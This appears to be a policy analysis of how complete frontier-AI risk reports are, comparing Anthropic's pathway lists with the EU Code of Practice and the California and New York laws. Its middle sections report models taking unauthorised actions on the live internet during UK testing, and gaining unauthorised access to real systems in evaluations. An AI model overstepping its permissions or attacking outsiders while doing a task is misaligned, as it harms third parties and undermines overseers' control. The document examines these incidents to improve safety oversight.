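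The objection is strongest against safeguards designed for a particular pathway and weaker against general facts about the models. If a model has no dangerous goals, that reduces the risk from unlisted pathways as much as from listed ones. But the evidence for such facts comes from tests and monitoring that Anthropic's staff also designed with certain dangers in mind. The definitions have a similar bias. Misalignment counts as "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways, and thezvi worries that this encourages people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

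Anthropic could test how well its safeguards cover pathways missing from its list by finishing the safeguards, asking outsiders who have not seen the list to write new pathways, and counting how many the safeguards would handle. The test would need a fairly large number of pathways. Even if Anthropic had set aside its eight current pathways while designing the safeguards, and the safeguards had then handled all eight, the failure rate on similar pathways could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/8)). With 20 successes out of 20, the upper limit would be 14%. These percentages assume that the outsiders' pathways are a fair sample of the ones Anthropic has missed, which is optimistic, and they do not account for how much harm each pathway could do.

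Outside review is another way to test Claim 7. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at the company, can request an external review of the report, but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic did ask a copy of Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal documents and messages. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and made three criticisms, including that part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Such a check can reveal that the company left out something it knew, but it is less suited to finding a pathway that the company never recorded.

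### A listed threat in an unlisted place

The August report also corrects a mistake in the February report's account of chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic listed the threat that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain such weapons, described filters that block dangerous answers, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

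Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk in February as low rather than very low. It also concedes that an attacker could probably have found work with one of its vendors, many of which did not screen people well enough.

Staff then had a model search every message people had sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice. That conclusion is reasonable, but the February rating was about what could have happened.

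Anthropic had overestimated how much of the harm the filters would prevent, because it had overlooked a place where they were not running. In the August formula, this error was in U. It would not have shown up in a term for unlisted pathways, because the threat and the filters were both on the list.

A small gap can have a large effect on U. Suppose the filters stop 99% of dangerous attempts wherever they run, and 1% of attempts take place where they do not. The share that gets through is

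0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 2%

or twice what the company believed. If 5% of attempts take place there, the share is about 6%. The relevant percentage is the share of dangerous attempts, not of all conversations, and an attacker who learned of the gap would make every attempt there.

H73 on the Nimrod was also a listed danger with a rating that the evidence did not support, but people on that project had left the entry open and knew that work remained, whereas Anthropic's entry looked finished. A developer can guard against this with a table that checks each threat against every place where people or software can reach a model, including test environments and contractors' tools. An empty cell would prompt somebody to ask whether the filters run there. The table still would not help if nobody remembered to include the feedback platforms.

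The Next Web also quotes Anthropic as saying that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right, because a search that missed one serious gap for eleven months is more likely to have missed others, even after the company has fixed that one.

A threat can also appear in a report without affecting its conclusion. In April, Anthropic discussed the possibility that misalignment in one part of a deployment could spread to others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely praises that analysis but notes that the later sections, including the overall risk assessment, never refer to it. Spreading misalignment could make several of the eight existing pathways more likely at once, so it isn't a separate ninth pathway, and an analyst who considers each pathway separately can easily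 leave it out of all of them.

### The UK test incident

Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in July 2026, during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

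None of the eight pathways fits this well. Six are about what a model does inside Anthropic, and the other two are about research at rival AI developers and decisions in major governments. The institute belongs to a government, but was testing the model's cyber abilities, not relying on it for government decisions. One pathway involves hidden weaknesses in code, but Anthropic describes it as a way of compromising Anthropic's own systems to benefit later models, whereas these unauthorised actions took place on the live internet.

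Anthropic also cannot easily exclude the incident from the August report's scope by treating it as an honest mistake. The company defines misalignment to include anything a reasonable person would find illegal or clearly objectionable. A series of unauthorised actions probably meets that definition, unless the model wrongly believed it had permission.

Anthropic could fairly reply that its list is about catastrophes. One incident during a test does not refute the claim that nearly all catastrophic risk passes through the eight pathways. The company also does not treat cyberattack as a separate catastrophic threat model, a choice that thezvi understands but considers odd. And ordinary customers do not use the model under the test's conditions.

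That reply addresses the incident better than the behaviour behind it. If a model will attack outsiders to complete a task, the damage depends on the target. Some software projects supply code to many organisations, and a successful attack on one of them could cause large-scale harm without any of the eight intermediate outcomes. The risk from such attacks therefore belongs in R_unlisted, and Claim 7 has to show that it is low.

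The pilot's rules for deciding when the report no longer applied had the same limitation. Anthropic wrote that its conclusions would be in doubt if, for example, a model that had passed an alignment audit attempted an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action that could substantially raise the risk of a listed pathway. This was a better safeguard than a fixed expiry date, but an egregious action unrelated to the listed pathways would not necessarily trigger a new assessment.

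Anthropic responded by raising its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test. The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence about the arguments themselves. The August list still contains the same eight pathways as February's.

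Three other incidents are evidence about how quickly the company would notice an unlisted threat. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after an error in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. thezvi reports that 141,006 test runs had this unintended connection, and that Anthropic discovered the problem only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Monitoring may be better during ordinary work inside the company than it was in these evaluations. But Anthropic relies on noticing early attempts so that it can contain threats it has not foreseen, and here several attempts succeeded before anyone noticed.

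Anthropic could add a ninth pathway for cases where a model attacks outsiders while doing an assigned task. It would then have to state how often its models do this, which safeguards apply and what the worst target might be. All four incidents happened in test environments, so those would need the same scrutiny as products.

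## How the EU code and US state laws define what must be covered

Anthropic chose for itself which pathways its risk reports would cover, and Google DeepMind never defined the severe harm its scheming case was meant to rule out. A top-down argument is complete only relative to a stated set of outcomes, so a developer who chooses those outcomes can leave out inconvenient ones. Lawmakers can choose the outcomes instead. The EU code names four risks and requires developers to look for others. California and New York laws define a catastrophe by its size and cause.

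### Four named risks and a search for more

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of a Code of Practice, published in 2025, that sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. But the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it.

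The steps for identifying risks are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
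- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They first compile a list of candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. Signatories must consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

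Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The Code gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour, and 13 features of its configuration and surroundings. Finally, signatories decide which candidates are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

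Signatories develop scenarios of how each risk, whether named in the Code or found in the search, might occur. For cyber offence, one scenario might involve criminals using the AI model to find a flaw in hospital software. Signatories then use the scenarios to model the pathways to harm.

### No stopping rule for the search

The Code contains no test for whether a set of scenarios is complete. Signatories must write an "appropriate" number of them, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That definition doesn't help a developer decide whether to add another scenario.

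Providers repeat the whole process until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk across all identified risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Each repetition includes another search for risks, but providers repeat the process only if they find an unacceptable risk. A provider that misses a serious risk and finds the others acceptable can therefore stop after a single search.

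Other provisions partly compensate. Signatories must run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, although the Code requires these as part of analysing a risk already identified. The Code comes closest to allowing for the remainder by requiring a safety margin that reflects the limits of signatories' risk assessments, including how accurate similar assessments have been. Since the glossary counts identification as part of assessment, a developer that has overlooked risks before should leave a larger margin.

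Signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, much as the reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to do. They must update their reports if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines that justification. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A developer still has a reason to find few additional risks, because each one brings more testing, modelling and reporting. Its report must describe how it searched for risks, but the reporting rules don't explicitly require it to explain why it dropped each candidate. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, must give a technical basis for screening out an initiating event. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions, which should reveal some poorly justified exclusions but not a risk that nobody considered.

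### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two harms. Either more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

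- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires both a harm above the threshold and one of three listed mechanisms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold and the mechanisms as four separate items, which could suggest that any one is enough.

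Legislators also excluded risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software combined with the model if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version replaces the original term "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, mechanisms and exclusions as SB 53.

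California's definition had itself changed during drafting. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 people, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes its wider treatment of connected events:

| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A dangerous capability, in a single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
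| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The three mechanisms, in a single incident |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Specified conduct related to weapons, or autonomous conduct |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The three mechanisms, in a single incident |

California's legislators halved the draft's casualty threshold but dropped its wording about schemes and courses of conduct. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks 40 hospitals over a year and kills three people in each attack. The 120 deaths could count together as one course of conduct under the draft, but no single attack comes near the threshold in the final law.

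New York's definition also has less effect than it would have had under the first version of the law, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit. The amended version drops both rules. In both states, the definition now mainly determines what large developers must cover in their published safety frameworks and risk summaries. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

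The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but the law firm Cooley advised companies to keep complying unless Congress or the courts intervene.

The EU Code and the two states' laws don't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so developers still choose how low the risk must be, even where public rules determine which outcomes must be covered.

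### A disaster by an unlisted mechanism

Suppose an AI agent writes an update for the software that controls drug pumps in a group of hospitals, and an engineer reviews and approves it. The update contains an unintentional error that makes the pumps give overdoses overnight, and 60 patients die.

One update caused all the deaths, so the disaster meets the threshold for a single incident. But the model did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack, commit one of the listed crimes or evade anyone's control. By the plain words of the definition, this is not a catastrophic risk, and neither state's law requires a developer to cover it. The same would be true without the engineer, because an honest error is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. But both laws leave other legal duties in place, so the developer might still be liable for negligence or a defective product.

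Under the EU Code, the developer would at least have to consider the risk. It fits none of the four named risks, but the examples signatories must draw on include major accidents, and the Code lists unreliable performance and access to physical systems as possible sources of risk. The developer would then have to decide whether the risk is systemic. It could argue that it isn't, because older models also write faulty code and the risk is therefore not specific to the most advanced ones. The AI Office could reply that hospitals would trust only the most advanced models with such work. If the risk is systemic, the developer must bring it down to an acceptable level; otherwise, the Code requires nothing further.

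State law also appears to leave out a much more familiar threat, cyberattacks directed by a person. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power station. The EU code classes this as cyber offence, one of its four named risks. In California and New York, the mechanism for cyberattacks applies only if there is no meaningful human oversight, and here the criminal is supervising the model. Read literally, the definition excludes the attack however much damage it does, unless the model also evades someone's control. Yet the worked example in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template is a model helping people attack critical infrastructure.

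### Completeness by definition

Let T mean that a single incident causes harm above the threshold, and let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the three mechanisms. Leaving aside the exclusions, both states define the outcome as

T ∧ (M₁ ∨ M₂ ∨ M₃)

If a developer splits "no catastrophe as the law defines it" into three branches, one for each mechanism, the side claim that the branches cover every case is true by definition and needs no evidence. The developer still has to search within each branch, for example for the ways a model could evade control.

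But the definition leaves out every case of T in which none of the mechanisms occurs, including the drug pumps. Suppose each mechanism has at most a 0.01% chance of causing harm above the threshold, and all other causes together have at most 0.05%. The developer can correctly report a catastrophic risk of no more than 0.03%, although the chance of any disaster of that size could be as high as 0.08%. The report would mislead only readers who take "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense.

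The word "foreseeable" narrows the definition further by excluding threats that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. A company cannot use it to excuse a careless search, because courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not what the company thought of.

### Fixed lists against open definitions

If every developer reports on the same risks, readers can compare the reports and notice when a risk is missing. California's legislators wanted standardised reporting because not all developers were voluntarily providing enough consistent information. The EU Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of capability for each of its four named risks, including at least one level the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

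Fixed lists are also easier to enforce. When Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version already specified kinds of conduct, so she was not objecting to an open-ended definition of harm, but her objection applies more strongly to a duty to find every danger. A court can easily establish that a developer never assessed weapons risk, but would find it much harder to establish that the developer should have thought of drug pumps.

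A public list can include threats that a developer's own list omits. None of Anthropic's eight pathways fits a model that attacks outsiders while doing an assigned task, but both states' lists include an unsupervised cyberattack.

The main argument for open definitions is that lawmakers cannot foresee every harm either, and their lists are slow to change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but not to its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in yearly reports from 2028. In the EU, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

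Lawmakers could also specify how large a harm must be and leave its causes open. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement like this, where regulators require developers to model scenarios, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with risk limits set in advance. The drug pumps would then be covered because of the deaths, whatever the mechanism. But developers would struggle to meet such a duty at present. Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios tend to concentrate on one area, such as cyber risk, and usually don't follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

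The EU code combines a fixed minimum with an open search, and how well this works depends on whether regulators examine the search. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

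Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things such as computing power and test results. Officials can verify a test result by rerunning the test, but to check a developer's claim that it found no systemic risks beyond the four named ones, they would have to search for other risks themselves.
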